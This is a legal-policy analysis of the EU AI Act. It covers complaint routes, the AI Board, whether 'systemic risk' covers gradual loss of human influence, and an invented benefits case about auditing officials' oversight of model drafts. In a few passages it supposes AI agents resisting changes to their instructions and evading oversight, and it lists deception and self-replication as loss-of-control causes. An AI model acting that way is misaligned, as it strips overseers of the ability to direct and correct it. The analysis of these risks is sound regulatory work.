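| Who | Subject | Deadline for the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel, by qualified alert | Any general-purpose model | 2 weeks |
| National authority asking for the panel's help | The authority's own market surveillance | 2 weeks |
| National authority asking the office to act under Article 75 | AI systems the office supervises | 4 months |
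| Downstream provider | A model provider's duties | None stated |
| Any person or organisation | AI systems the office supervises | None stated |

If the parking chatbot handled a resident's appeal badly, the resident would have to go to the national authority, because a software firm, rather than the AI company, made the system. If the council had bought the chatbot directly from the AI company, the resident could use the Commission's tool. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, lists affected individuals, consumers and public interest organisations among those who may use it. Few residents will know which company built the model behind a council website, but the AI Office can pass a misdirected complaint to the right authority if the complainant agrees.

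PPC Land noticed that the tool's list of excluded systems doesn't match the law. For example, the tool excludes everything under point 8 of Annex III, including systems meant to influence voting, but the AI Office does supervise those systems when the same developer built both the system and its underlying model. Someone with a valid complaint about such a system might therefore conclude that the office wouldn't accept it.

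A resident could also approach a national body that protects fundamental rights, such as an equality body. Since the Omnibus, these bodies can ask the market surveillance authority for documents kept under the Act, and the authority must obtain them from the provider or the council if necessary.

The council's clerks may also be able to use the AI Office's anonymous whistleblower tool. According to the Commission's complaints pages, the tool is open to eligible people professionally connected to providers or deployers, which could include a clerk.

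Anyone can send evidence informally to members of the scientific panel, who may use it in an alert. Civil society groups and standardisation bodies have seats on the Advisory Forum, according to The Brussels Times. The forum advises on general-purpose models among other subjects, but it can't issue a qualified alert. Dantas, who attended the forum's first meeting, reports in *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act* that the AI Office sets the agenda and runs the meetings. The afternoon session of that first meeting was about draft guidelines on which AI systems count as high-risk. The Board can invite forum members to its sub-groups, which would give them a chance to speak to national officials directly.

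### The Board's record on general-purpose models

The Board's most important known decision on models came on 1 August 2025, when it and the Commission confirmed that the Code of Practice was an adequate way for providers to show compliance. At the March 2025 meeting, Board members had welcomed changes in the Code's third draft, and several had asked for more consultation with member states and more time to respond. The AI Office's safety team also briefed them on recent advances in AI, and the minutes record a "keen interest" in working more closely on safety.

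The public record for 2026 is thinner. The European Commission's *Seventh AI Board meeting* (2026) describes discussions of the following:

- the Commission's plan for expanding Europe's AI industry
- a draft code on labelling AI-generated content
- progress on the Omnibus
- national regulatory sandboxes, where companies can try out AI systems under supervision

The notice lists no item on supervising model providers, though it mentions unspecified "other updates" on the Act. This isn't surprising, because the meeting took place more than four months before enforcement began. If the duty to report "any measure" is as broad as it looks, the AI Office had to tell the Board about its requests to model providers in August and November. The Commission doesn't appear to have published the Board's response.

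### Scrutiny, delay and national interest

Involving member states could make the AI Office more careful. The office is part of the European Commission, which also promotes AI, and it would find it harder to drop a case quietly if 27 governments knew about it. But the Board shares this conflict of interest, since it also discusses how to get companies to adopt more AI.

The Board's own history partly supports the fear of delay. In March 2025 it set up a sub-group to review its rules of procedure, which need a two-thirds majority (18 of 27 countries) to be adopted. Eight months later, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU's AI regulatory body set to retain rotating leadership model until mid-2026* that a plan to elect the chair had stalled because governments couldn't agree on the changes. Cyprus chaired the March 2026 meeting under the old rotating system.

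That dispute concerned something the member states decide for themselves. They cannot veto a request for information or a fine on a model provider, so they have much less opportunity to delay either. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) notes researchers' concern that enforcement of the Act could be uneven because national authorities still handle so much of it. This is a good reason to worry about the rules on AI systems, but a weaker one for models, which the Commission supervises alone.

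National interest is harder to judge. France is home to Mistral AI and might plausibly argue for gentle treatment of the company, but the Board's minutes wouldn't necessarily show it. They attribute opinions to "several" members without naming countries, and the Board agreed in March 2025 that representatives who want their position recorded must say so. Informing 27 governments before acting on an alert also creates a risk that someone will warn the company. The AI Office can reduce that risk by telling the Board late and briefly, but this weakens the Board's scrutiny.

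Member states could contribute most on dangers that develop slowly, provided that they ask their national authorities to look for them. When an AI agent is attacking hospitals, there is no time to collect opinions from 27 member states, and the Act sensibly doesn't require the Commission to wait for them. But if public bodies are losing the ability to check their software over ten years, a few months of consultation would do little harm, and the national authorities know more about those bodies than the AI Office does.

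## Whether the definition of systemic risk covers gradual loss of human influence

Article 55 of the AI Act requires model providers to assess and mitigate only systemic risks. If national authorities told the AI Office that councils across Europe could no longer check their software, the office would have to show that this was a systemic risk before it could make providers address it under that article. Article 3(65) defines the term without mentioning human influence. The definition includes harm to "the society as a whole", but legal scholars disagree about how far the rest of the sentence narrows those words. Enforcement began only in August 2026, so there is probably no Court of Justice judgment on the question.

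### What Article 3(65) requires

Appendix 1 of the Code of Practice, by Samwald and colleagues, reprints the definition and draws three essential characteristics from it:

- The risk is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models".
- It has "a significant impact on the Union market". This can be due to the models' reach, or to actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
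- It "can be propagated at scale across the value chain".

A systemic risk also requires a harm, because Article 3(2) defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. In the parking council example, the harm would be that residents lose appeals they should have won and nobody at the council can tell, not the clerks' retirement itself. On a national scale, it might be that ministers and parliaments can no longer change how the state treats people, even though they keep the legal power to do so. An argument under Article 3(65) has to name a harm of this sort, because a general decline in influence is too vague for anyone to estimate its probability or severity.

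Even lawyers who specialise in the Act find the definition hard to apply. Chair AI Regulation's *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP* discusses a paper by Theodoros Karathanasis, who criticises the use of both "high-impact" and "significant impact" in one sentence because it can confuse the source of a risk with its effects. Christoph Winter, who edits a legal commentary on these rules, told the Institute for Law & AI that many of the most important provisions have more than one reasonable interpretation.

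### The link to the most advanced models

The most difficult condition is that the risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, in other words to those of the most advanced models. A council could come to depend on a fairly modest model, and many offices already depend on software that contains no AI at all. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, consider three things that "specific" could mean:

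- Only the most advanced models pose this kind of risk. Almost nothing would then qualify, because older models can also help with cyberattacks or disinformation.
- The most advanced models make the risk significantly greater. Help with biological weapons would qualify if leading models helped attackers much more than older ones did.
- The most advanced models have the capability in question, whether or not other models have it too. Writing text would be enough, so large-scale discrimination could count.

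Hacker and colleagues would prefer a broad law, but they conclude that the Act requires newer models to pose a significantly greater risk than older ones. This fits the definition of risk in Article 3(2), which allows for degrees, and recital 110, which states that systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities. The Commission's guidelines also treat high-impact capabilities as particular to the most advanced models, which rules out ordinary text generation. On this reading, a risk that older and newer models pose about equally isn't systemic, however large it is.

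Anyone arguing for inclusion must therefore show that leading models make a loss of human influence much more likely or more serious than older models do. This may well be true, because the last gains in capability could let models replace staff they previously only assisted. As a hypothetical example, suppose an older model can settle 60 of every 100 parking appeals correctly without help, and a leading model can settle 97. A council using the older model still needs clerks for the other 40, and people who decide that many appeals know the rules well enough to spot mistakes in the rest. With the leading model, only three appeals in 100 need a clerk, which is too few to keep a team employed or in practice.

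A provider could answer that a council short of money might replace its clerks even with the older model, and accept worse decisions. Some councils probably would. The legal argument most needs evidence on the difference between older and leading models.

*Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the digital rights organisation CDT Europe, rejects the comparison altogether. It criticises a draft of the Code that applied a similar test, and argues that once a model is advanced enough to belong in the class, its provider should also assess familiar risks that the model's scale makes worse. It cites research in which larger language models understood African-American English better than smaller ones but were more prejudiced against it, so a social harm can grow with capability. CDT's reading would make the gradual loss of human influence much easier to include, but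 it would give the word "specific" very little effect.

### The Union market and society as a whole

Article 3(65) requires a systemic risk to have an impact on the Union market, but losing influence over the state sounds like a political harm. Hacker and colleagues consider two readings of the market requirement. A narrow reading would count only economic interests, perhaps because the Act rests partly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonise rules for its internal market. They prefer a broader reading that treats the Union market as a space designed by law, with fundamental rights as part of the design. They admit that the wording doesn't settle the question, since the definition requires a market impact in addition to the harm.

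Palumbo (2026), in *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation*, reaches much the same conclusion by comparing the Act with the Digital Services Act. The Digital Services Act has the same treaty basis but refers to systemic risks "in the Union", without mentioning a market. Since both laws serve the internal market, Palumbo thinks the difference in wording may not matter in practice.

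Some forms of gradual loss would meet even the narrow test. If AI took over a large share of paid work, the effect on the market would be obvious. Public bodies' dependence on AI is less obviously a market matter, but Article 3(65) allows the impact to come from the models' reach. Carey (2025) notes in *Regulating Uncertainty* that Annex XIII treats 10,000 registered business users as an indicator of high impact. A model used by half of Europe's public bodies would easily have enough reach.

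Palumbo also thinks the words "society as a whole" make the list of protected interests effectively open-ended. He connects the phrase with long-term consequences whose link to AI is hard to establish, such as the automation of work, unemployment and inequality. These examples resemble the first steps in Kulveit and colleagues' argument about how people lose influence.

The harm must still be actual or reasonably foreseeable. A provider could object that nobody can reasonably foresee people losing power when specialists such as Kulveit and Davidson disagree about whether it will happen at all. This objection is strong against a claim that humanity will permanently lose control of its institutions, but weak against a claim that many public bodies will lose the ability to check decisions made with a particular model. That is a much smaller loss, and a provider could foresee it from its own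 sales.

### Spread across the value chain

The value chain in the parking example runs from the AI company through the software firm to the council. Hacker and colleagues describe the spread that the AI Act covers as vertical, from a model into the products other companies build on it. They contrast this with the horizontal spread of harmful content among users, which the Digital Services Act covers.

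Gradual loss of influence spreads both along the AI value chain and outside it. A model's ability to decide appeals passes down the chain to hundreds of products, as does any error in how it interprets the rules. But a council may also dismiss its clerks because the next town did so and lowered its taxes. That pressure passes between councils without going through the AI company or the software firm. The links that Kulveit and colleagues describe between the economy, the state and culture also operate outside the chain.

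Article 3(65) requires only that the risk *can* spread down the value chain, so gradual loss of human influence can still qualify even though part of it spreads horizontally. The horizontal spread does make the provider's share smaller and harder to measure.

### What recital 110 adds

Recital 110 gives examples of systemic risks and makes clear that there are others. The examples include negative effects on democratic processes and on public and economic security, as well as unintended problems of control, in which a model doesn't act as people intend.

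Of these, democratic processes are the most relevant to a gradual loss of human influence. A parliament that can no longer tell how a ministry reaches its decisions has lost some of its power to hold the ministry to account, even if elections continue as before. The control problems in the recital mostly don't apply, because they concern models that depart from human intentions, and the parking chatbot did what the council wanted. The recital also gives the example of a chain reaction that could affect a whole city, but a chain reaction begins with a particular event, and a slow change may not.

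*Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a paper on legal responsibility for advanced AI, describes the Act's recitals as "nonbinding but clarifying". Recital 110 therefore supports reading "society as a whole" to include democratic institutions, but anyone relying on it must still show that the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities.

### Context and purpose

The European Commission's report on responsibilities within AI companies uses the standard methods for interpreting EU law. Literal interpretation starts from the ordinary meaning of the words, systematic interpretation uses the surrounding text and related laws, and purposive (teleological) interpretation is based on the rule's purpose. The report also applies proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle that a rule should have a practical effect.

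Taken literally, Article 3(65) covers the harm fairly easily but makes the link to advanced capabilities hard to prove. The surrounding articles suggest a somewhat looser link. Under Article 51, the Commission can designate a model because its *impact* is equivalent to that of a model with high-impact capabilities. If every systemic risk had to come from leading capabilities, the Commission could designate a widely used but less capable model, and its provider would have no systemic risks to assess. Designation for impact would then have little practical effect, which counts against such a strict reading. Hacker and colleagues, however, consider high-impact capabilities essential to any finding of systemic risk.

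CDT adds that providers must report serious incidents that breach fundamental rights, and that the Commission may write its own rules if technical standards neglect those rights. CDT argues that it would be odd to protect fundamental rights in those articles but ignore them when identifying systemic risks. Reading the definition alongside the Act's other articles also supports the opposite view. The Act's detailed rules on human oversight are in the chapter on high-risk systems, and legislators did not give model providers the same duty, so they apparently expected the makers and deployers of high-risk systems to preserve human oversight.

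The Act's purpose favours reading the definition to include gradual loss of human influence. Article 1, in the ETO copy of the Act, combines the internal market and support for innovation with the promotion of "human-centric" AI and a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, "including democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection". A court that took this language seriously would hesitate to exclude a serious threat to democratic government just because it developed slowly. But the aim of supporting innovation and the principle of proportionality would limit what the Commission could require. The Commission could more easily justify a duty to study how public bodies use a model than an order to withdraw the model.

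### Appendix 1 of the Code of Practice

For the companies that have signed the Code, Appendix 1 turns the definition into a working list. Signatories must always assess four "specified systemic risks":

- helping people to cause chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control
- helping people to carry out large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do

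Samwald and colleagues define "loss of control" as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", although the name suggests the gradual loss of human influence. The council can still switch its chatbot off. Saying that it has lost this ability in practice, because it can't manage without the software, would stretch the definition. The Code also lists possible causes such as deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in a model's goals, none of which are present in an office full of software that follows instructions.

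Harmful manipulation covers a little more, since a model that systematically slanted its advice to ministers could distort government decisions. But the word "strategic" seems to exclude cases in which officials stop thinking for themselves because the advice is usually good.

Signatories must also compile a list of possible risks, beyond the four specified ones, to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They must draw on examples in the Code, which include risks to democratic processes and economic security and "risks from concentration of power". A signatory must therefore consider whether its model could help a few people gain power over everyone else. It may then decide that the risk isn't systemic and take no further action on it.

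That decision must take account of the three essential characteristics from Article 3(65) and six contributing ones. Gradual loss of human influence fits some of the contributing characteristics much better than others.

| Contributing characteristic | Does gradual loss of influence have it? |
|---|---|
| Grows with a model's capabilities | Partly. Better models can replace more people, but weaker ones replace some. |
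| Grows with a model's reach | Yes |
| Can happen faster than safeguards can respond | Usually not |
| Can trigger other risks or chain reactions | Yes, if losses in the economy, the state and culture reinforce each other |
| Difficult or impossible to reverse | Probably, once the people with the necessary skills have gone |
| A few actors or events can cause disproportionate harm | Only where a small group uses AI to gain power |

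A slow risk can still be systemic, because speed is only a contributing characteristic. Of the contributing characteristics, difficulty of reversal is the best argument for covering gradual loss of human influence. If a council relies on software to decide appeals, training people to decide them without it could take years, especially if nobody who remembers the work is left to teach them.

The Code also lists possible sources of systemic risk, including several that describe the setting in which people use a model, such as the level of human oversight, the number of users, the vulnerability of the social environment and interactions with other AI systems. Under a recital on precaution, signatories should extrapolate current adoption rates when they identify risks. A company that did this would have to ask how many public bodies will rely on its model in a few years, although the Code doesn't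 specify how far ahead to look.

Hacker and colleagues doubt that companies will examine the wider risk types closely, because the Code clearly concentrates on the four specified risks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also treats the two groups of risks differently in its summary of the chapter. A company that wanted to do as little as possible would probably write a short paragraph concluding that concentration of power is not specific to high-impact capabilities.

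### How societal risks fared between drafts

Researchers had proposed much longer lists. In December 2024, Risto Uuk and colleagues published *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*. Carey counts thirteen main entries and fifty supporting factors in it, and Palumbo cites it as scholarship that treats the Act's definition as essentially open-ended.

The first draft of the Code listed six systemic risks. CDT (2024) objected that the draft paid too little attention to existing, documented risks to fundamental rights and too much to theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood. The second part of that objection would also have applied to the gradual loss of human influence because, although it is a societal risk like the ones CDT wanted to add, it is so far about as theoretical as the safety risks CDT wanted to play down.

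The second draft divided the list into systemic risks and "additional risks for consideration", and put risks to fundamental rights and public security in the second, weaker group. The third draft, published in March 2025, kept a weaker group and made it optional. Tech Policy Press quotes the drafters' explanation that companies would have to define tiers of risk only for the selected risks. A company could therefore have left the others out of its plans for when a model becomes too dangerous to release.

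Many organisations protested:

- In *Civil society’s urgent warning* (2025), a group of organisations objected to voluntary treatment of fundamental rights, child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent.
- CAIDP, a research group that took part in the drafting, criticised the downgrading of threats to democratic processes.
- The European consumer organisation, in BEUC's *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act’s Code of Practice*, argued that the Act left ample room for stronger consumer protection.
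- Laura Lazaro Cabrera of CDT Europe told Euronews (2025) that the draft confirmed fears that assessing the most serious rights risks would remain optional.

Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI model providers see EU legislators raise ‘great concern’*, reported on 25 March that the lawmakers and the minister who had negotiated the Act had written to the Commission, arguing that ranking systemic risks in this way contradicted the Act. Fortune (2025) put the letter in the context of heavier lobbying by American AI companies and reported the lawmakers' concern that the Commission might be trying to please the Trump administration.

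Hacker and colleagues describe the final text of July 2025 as a compromise. The wider risk types became part of the process every signatory must follow, but they count as specified risks only where manipulation affects rights or democracy. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators, told IAPP that important provisions on fundamental rights had survived, but he and four other members of the European Parliament accused the Commission of allowing last-minute removals and weaker provisions on assessing risks.

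Supporters of including gradual loss can point out that, after a long fight, the final text includes democratic processes and concentration of power. Opponents can reply that the drafters repeatedly declined to add such risks to the specified list. The negotiators' letter is some evidence of what lawmakers meant, but they wrote it after the EU had adopted the Act, and a court would start with the Act's wording.

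### The case for inclusion

Hacker and colleagues compared definitions of systemic risk from finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems. They found four recurring features: large scale, harm to a whole society that exceeds the sum of individual harms, possible irreversibility, and complex effects that nobody can fully predict. The gradual loss of human influence has all four. For example, if no public body in a state has staff who can check its software, the harm to the state is greater than the sum of the minor problems this causes each council.

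Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines systemic risk more narrowly than the general idea. Hacker and colleagues criticise the Act for this, and they want legislators to define systemic risk separately from deciding which companies have extra duties. The AI Office has to apply the current definition until the EU amends the Act.

The chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter want it to remain narrow. They state on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page that they assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have the chapter's duties. They ask the Commission to declare that these duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. This would keep a small office focused on a few dangerous abilities, but it would also exclude most forms of gradual loss of human influence unless someone could show that frontier models make them much worse.

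### The case against, and replies

The most obvious objection is that the harm comes from many models and many adopters. In finance, where the term comes from, systemic risk is the risk that an entire system breaks down, not just one part. Each bank can look sound while all of them hold the same bad loans. The AI Act, by contrast, gives each provider duties for its own models. Hacker and colleagues list failures across several models and the embedding of AI in institutions as separate levels of systemic risk that the Act handles poorly.

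A partial reply is that Article 3(65) refers to "models" in the plural, and the Code requires providers to gather information that isn't tied to any one model, such as forecasts of general trends. The article *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that the Code also lists collusion and coordination failures between AI systems as sources of risk. A provider can therefore assess its contribution to a shared problem, but it is less clear what the provider could do to reduce that problem.

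Weaker models may also be enough to cause a gradual loss of human influence. If a council can replace its clerks with a weaker, cheaper model, strict duties on the makers of the best models won't prevent it. But weaker models can also help people with cyberattacks, and the Code still treats cyber offence as a systemic risk because leading models can make attacks much easier or more damaging.

The legal argument that the definition covers gradual loss of human influence is strongest when the models are new, which is also when the harm is hardest to see. Hacker and colleagues describe a "moving target problem", in which a model drops out of the most advanced group when better ones appear, although its risks haven't changed. Suppose councils lay off their clerks because a leading model of 2027 can do the work, and by 2030 every cheap model can do it too. The councils would be more dependent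 on AI by then, but the risk would no longer be specific to the most advanced models.

Providers will also object that none of them causes the loss alone, but Article 55 doesn't require a provider to be the sole cause of a risk before it has to assess and mitigate it. If five companies each supplied a fifth of Europe's councils and the Commission made one withdraw its model, its customers would probably move to the other four, and just as many councils would depend on AI. But the Commission could ask all five for the same modest steps, such as advising public customers on how to keep enough trained staff. If all five had to take these steps, none would lose business to a less careful rival.

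The Code's drafters gave a different reason in the third version for leaving out many societal risks, which was that other laws deal with them better. CDT replies that those laws leave large gaps. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The AI Act's assessment of effects on fundamental rights applies to public authorities and some private companies, but only for high-risk systems, and a chatbot for parking permits probably isn't one. Even when a system is high-risk, its maker has to manage only the risks it can reasonably reduce through the system's design or technical information, and redesigning the chatbot would not bring back the clerks.

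The objection about fines is the hardest to answer. The law should make clear what a company must do to avoid a penalty, and Carey argues that the Act's concept of systemic risk is too uncertain to do so. It leaves much of the detail to the companies. He cites EU rules on fishing nets that let small fish escape to protect stocks. Scientists later questioned the rules because catching the biggest fish removed the ones most likely to produce large offspring. Measures against the gradual loss of influence could fail in the same way if the theory behind them proved wrong.

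Voters and parliaments normally decide how much work a government hands to machines. According to Hacker and colleagues, Palumbo worries about how much political discretion such vague rules delegate, and to whom. That concern would arise immediately if a Commission department fined an American company because Danish ministries had come to rely on the company's model.

The Commission can avoid much of this difficulty by publishing its interpretation before it fines anyone. It says its guidelines for model providers aren't legally binding but will guide enforcement, and a new edition could explain when dependence on a model counts as a systemic risk. That would warn companies, although a court could still reject the interpretation. The Commission can't rewrite Article 3(65) itself. It can adjust the compute threshold and the criteria for designation through delegated acts, but, as Carey explains,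 such acts can't change an essential element of a law.

A fine for failing to consider the risk would be easier to defend than one for failing to prevent it. The Code names concentration of power and democratic processes, so a signatory could hardly claim it didn't know to examine them. For a company that hasn't signed, the Commission would have to rely on the definition alone.

### Which forms fit best

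Gradual loss of human influence best fits the definition of systemic risk when officials can no longer direct or stop AI agents. If a tax authority let agents run its collections and the agents began to resist changes to their instructions, the authority would have lost control in the Code's sense, even if it had handed over the work slowly. The risk would also depend on the agents' advanced abilities, such as long-term planning and evading oversight.

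The use of leading models to manipulate voters or ministers is covered nearly as well. It counts as harmful manipulation if it strategically distorts their beliefs or behaviour, and recital 110 mentions effects on democratic processes.

Concentration of power also has a good claim to count as a systemic risk. A government or company might use the most capable models to replace the officials, soldiers or engineers whose refusal would once have limited what it could do. The Code expressly requires signatories to consider risks from concentration of power. A few people could cause enormous harm in this way, and weaker models probably couldn't replace so many skilled people. Davidson also finds this version of the thesis the most convincing.

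Public bodies' dependence on AI, as in the parking council example, is a borderline case. It has reach, is hard to reverse, and at a large enough scale affects democratic processes. To show that it is specific to high-impact capabilities, the AI Office would need evidence that leading models cause a loss of skill and oversight that older ones didn't. With that evidence, the Office could reasonably ask providers to assess the risk, though a fine for failing to reduce it would be much harder to defend.

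The loss of workers' bargaining power fits the definition less well. Its effect on the Union market could be very large, but it would come from thousands of employers using many kinds of software, and governments already have taxes, labour law and social insurance to deal with it. A gradual drift of culture away from what people value fits worst. There is no agreed measure of the harm, and the drift would spread mostly between people and media companies, with only a distant connection to any particular model.

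## Preparing a case on human influence for the AI Office

A public body's dependence on AI is a borderline case under the Act's definition of systemic risk, so the AI Office's assessment would depend heavily on the evidence it received. The case below and all its figures are invented.

One general-purpose model drafts 40% of benefit decisions in 12 member states, or 4 million of the 10 million made each year. An official reads each draft, changes it if necessary and signs it. Officials now change 6% of the drafts, down from 22% two years ago. Software firms built the benefits systems in nine of the countries, and the model's developer built them in the other three. A member of the scientific panel found the percentages in the ministries' annual reports and wants the panel to send the AI Office a qualified alert.

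### A "concrete identifiable risk at Union level"

Under Article 90 of the AI Act, the panel may send an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level". The Act defines risk but not "concrete" or "identifiable", so interpreting those words starts with their ordinary meaning.

The risk is easy to identify. The alert could name the model, the ministries that use it and the people who might lose money. It could also explain that they would lose it if an official signed a wrong draft without noticing the error. The general thesis of Kulveit and colleagues would not be specific enough for an alert, because it names no model and no group of officials.

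Showing that the risk is concrete is harder. "Concrete" could mean that the risk rests on particular facts rather than theory alone, or that harm has begun or is close. The first meaning fits the Act better, since Article 90 requires only a reason to suspect and doesn't mention urgency, while the Commission's rules on interim measures do require it. A slow harm can therefore be concrete. But "officials are losing influence" is too general, and a falling percentage doesn't show that anyone wrongly lost a benefit. A concrete claim would be that officials now miss six wrong drafts in every 100, up from three two years ago.

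Twelve countries make up 44% of the member states, but the Act sets no minimum for "Union level". The company could argue that the problems are national rather than European, because each ministry bought its own system and runs its own benefits. The best reply is that all 12 depend on the same model. If an update made the model misread income from part-time work, the mistake could appear in 12 countries in the same week, and each national authority would see only its own share. If the ministries had chosen 12 different models, the panel would struggle to make a case against any one provider.

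The title of Article 90 refers to "systemic risks", but the ground for an alert leaves out the word "systemic". A provider could use the title to argue that the panel must show that a risk meets the whole definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65). Courts usually give an article's text more weight than its title, but the panel should prepare for the argument because the AI Office can later ask for steps to reduce a risk only if it is systemic.

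The panel could probably use the annual reports alone to show an identifiable risk at Union level, but it would need figures on errors to show that the risk is concrete.

### What the two percentages prove

Officials now change 6% of drafts, down from 22%. At 4 million drafts a year, that means 240,000 changed drafts instead of 880,000. The drop isn't proof that officials have stopped checking, because a better model needs fewer corrections.

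The table shows three situations that would each produce today's 6%. For simplicity, officials in all three change only wrong drafts and always correct them properly.

| Per 100 drafts | Wrong drafts | Caught by officials | Missed | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two years ago | 25 | 22 | 3 | 88% |
| Now, if the drafts improved | 7 | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| Now, if officials check less | 25 | 6 | 19 | 24% |
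| Now, if both happened | 12 | 6 | 6 | 50% |

If only the drafts improved, the ministries would issue about 40,000 wrong decisions a year, down from 120,000. If only the checking got worse, they would issue 760,000. If both happened, they would issue 240,000. A ministry that tested only the model would then report a success, because the model would make half as many mistakes as before, even though twice as many would reach claimants.

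More ordinary explanations are also possible. A ministry may have started by giving the model difficult claims and later added thousands of simple renewals, which rarely need changes. Managers may have told officials to justify every change in writing. The software may have begun to correct dates and addresses before the official sees the draft, so that those corrections no longer count. The panel member should ask each ministry about these possibilities before drawing any conclusion, and compare the same type of claim in both years.

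It would also help to know how long officials spend on a draft. *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026), a commentary by the American non-profit DG Humana, describes a hypothetical housing clerk who may change any placement on a ranked list of applicants but has 40 minutes for 200 names, or 12 seconds each. If benefits officials had so little time, a low change rate would be poor evidence that the drafts were good.

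### Re-checks, planted errors and work without the model

A blind re-check would distinguish between the situations in the table. Experienced caseworkers take a random sample of claims and decide each one from the claimant's file, without seeing the model's draft or the official's decision. Comparing their answers with both gives the share of wrong drafts, the share that officials caught, and the share they missed. It also reveals correct drafts that officials made worse, which are not in the table.

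A sample of 1,000 files per country would be enough. If officials really miss six errors in 100 drafts, a sample of that size would usually give an estimate between 4.5 and 7.5, which is precise enough to rule out both one and 19. If two caseworkers each spent half an hour on every file, checking 12,000 files from 12 countries would take 12,000 hours, or about seven full-time staff for a year. Each file needs two caseworkers because benefit rules leave room for judgement, and a disagreement between two careful people shouldn't count as an error by the model. Where the ministries still have drafts from two years ago, the caseworkers should also check a sample of those, because the "before" figures would otherwise be guesses.

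If the model is good, a re-check finds few errors of any one kind. To measure officials' attention directly, a ministry can put, say, 200 drafts with known mistakes among the ordinary ones, count how many the officials catch, and stop any they miss before they reach a claimant. Officials may resent this, so the ministry should tell them in advance that it runs such tests, but not when. It should publish results by office, not by individual, or officials will mainly learn to change drafts at random.

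Neither test shows whether officials could still decide without the model. To find out, the ministry would have to give them claims with no draft and measure their accuracy and speed. The invented case offers a comparison, because people still write 60% of the decisions. If the same officials write decisions and sign the model's drafts, they get plenty of practice, which would weaken the argument that they are losing their skill. If one team only signs drafts and another only writes decisions, the ministry can compare the two.

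Results for newer staff would be especially informative. Suppose officials who joined before the model was introduced decide 92% of claims correctly without it, and those who joined later decide 75% correctly. The average would still look tolerable, but it would fall each time an official from the earlier group retired.

The ministries should also work out what it would take to stop using the model. If deciding a claim without a draft takes 35 minutes longer, 4 million claims a year would take another 2.3 million hours. At 1,700 hours per person, that is nearly 1,400 extra officials across the 12 countries, all of whom would need training. A figure like this is better evidence of dependence than the change rate because it measures how hard it would be to do without the model.

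A systemic risk has to be specific to the most advanced models, so the panel member needs one more comparison, which could come from offices that use an older model on the same kind of claim. If officials there catch 85% of errors because they see errors so often, and officials with the new model catch half, the new model has plausibly made people less attentive. If both groups catch half, the problem is real but the case under Article 55 is weak.

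### Questions for the provider

Once the AI Office receives the case, it can send the AI company a request for information. The questions must relate to the company's duties, in this case mainly its duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks from the use of its model.

| Question | Use in assessing compliance with Article 55 | How the company could resist |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Which public bodies use the model, in which countries and sectors, and for what kinds of decision? | Strong. The company can't assess risks from use without some idea of the use. | It may know only its direct customers. |
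| 2. How have you assessed the risk that officials approve wrong drafts? Please send the documents. | Strong. This is the duty itself. | It could argue that the risk isn't systemic. |
| 3. What do your tests and records show about how often users correct the model, and how has this changed between versions? | Strong for tests, weaker for customers' data | Its contracts may forbid it to keep or study what customers write. |
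| 4. How many public customers rely on this model alone, and how long would they need to replace it? | Partial. It bears on how severe and how reversible the harm would be. | It could call this a matter of public purchasing, not of its own compliance. |
| 5. Who in the company is responsible for this risk, and what staff and information do they have? | Strong if the company signed the Code of Practice | If it hasn't signed, it could reply that Article 55 doesn't prescribe how it organises itself. |

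The second question should produce the most information, because either answer is useful. If the company has assessed the risk, the office can judge the assessment. If it hasn't, it must explain why, which would be difficult for a signatory because the Code tells signatories to consider risks to democratic processes and risks from too little human oversight.

The fifth comes from Commitment 8 of the Code. According to the European Commission report on that commitment, companies must give the people responsible for systemic risk enough staff, money, computing power and access to information. A company might name a responsible manager who has never seen any figures on how public bodies use the model. The office could then criticise something specific within the company without having to prove what had happened in 12 ministries.

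The fourth question is the one the company has the best grounds to resist. The office could narrow it by asking only for what the company already knows, such as which customers have contracts for a backup model and what it has told customers about when old versions will be withdrawn. AI companies retire models regularly, so this one has probably thought about how customers will cope.

Trade secrets are a weaker ground for refusing to answer. The Act obliges the Commission to protect them, so the company can mark parts of its answer as confidential but still has to supply those parts.

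### What only the ministries know

The ministries and their software firms hold most of the evidence that would decide the case:

- how often officials change drafts, and why
- how many wrong decisions officials sign
- how much time and training officials get
- how many claimants appeal, and how many of them win
- whether anyone has a plan for working without the model

The AI Office can't use its powers over model providers to demand any of this, including the 22% and 6% figures. The panel member has those figures only because the ministries chose to publish them, and a ministry that disliked the attention could leave them out of next year's report.

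In the three countries where the AI company built the benefits system, the AI Office also supervises that system. It could order the company to explain how the software presents drafts and records changes, and to give the office access to the software. If the company runs the software on its own servers, it may also have the change rates. The office would still have no such power over the ministry that employs the officials.

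National authorities should eventually be able to find out more. The Act's high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to judge whether people qualify for essential benefits. Deployers must assign oversight of these systems to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A software firm might claim an exception for systems that only prepare a human decision, but the exception doesn't apply to systems that profile people, as benefits systems often do.

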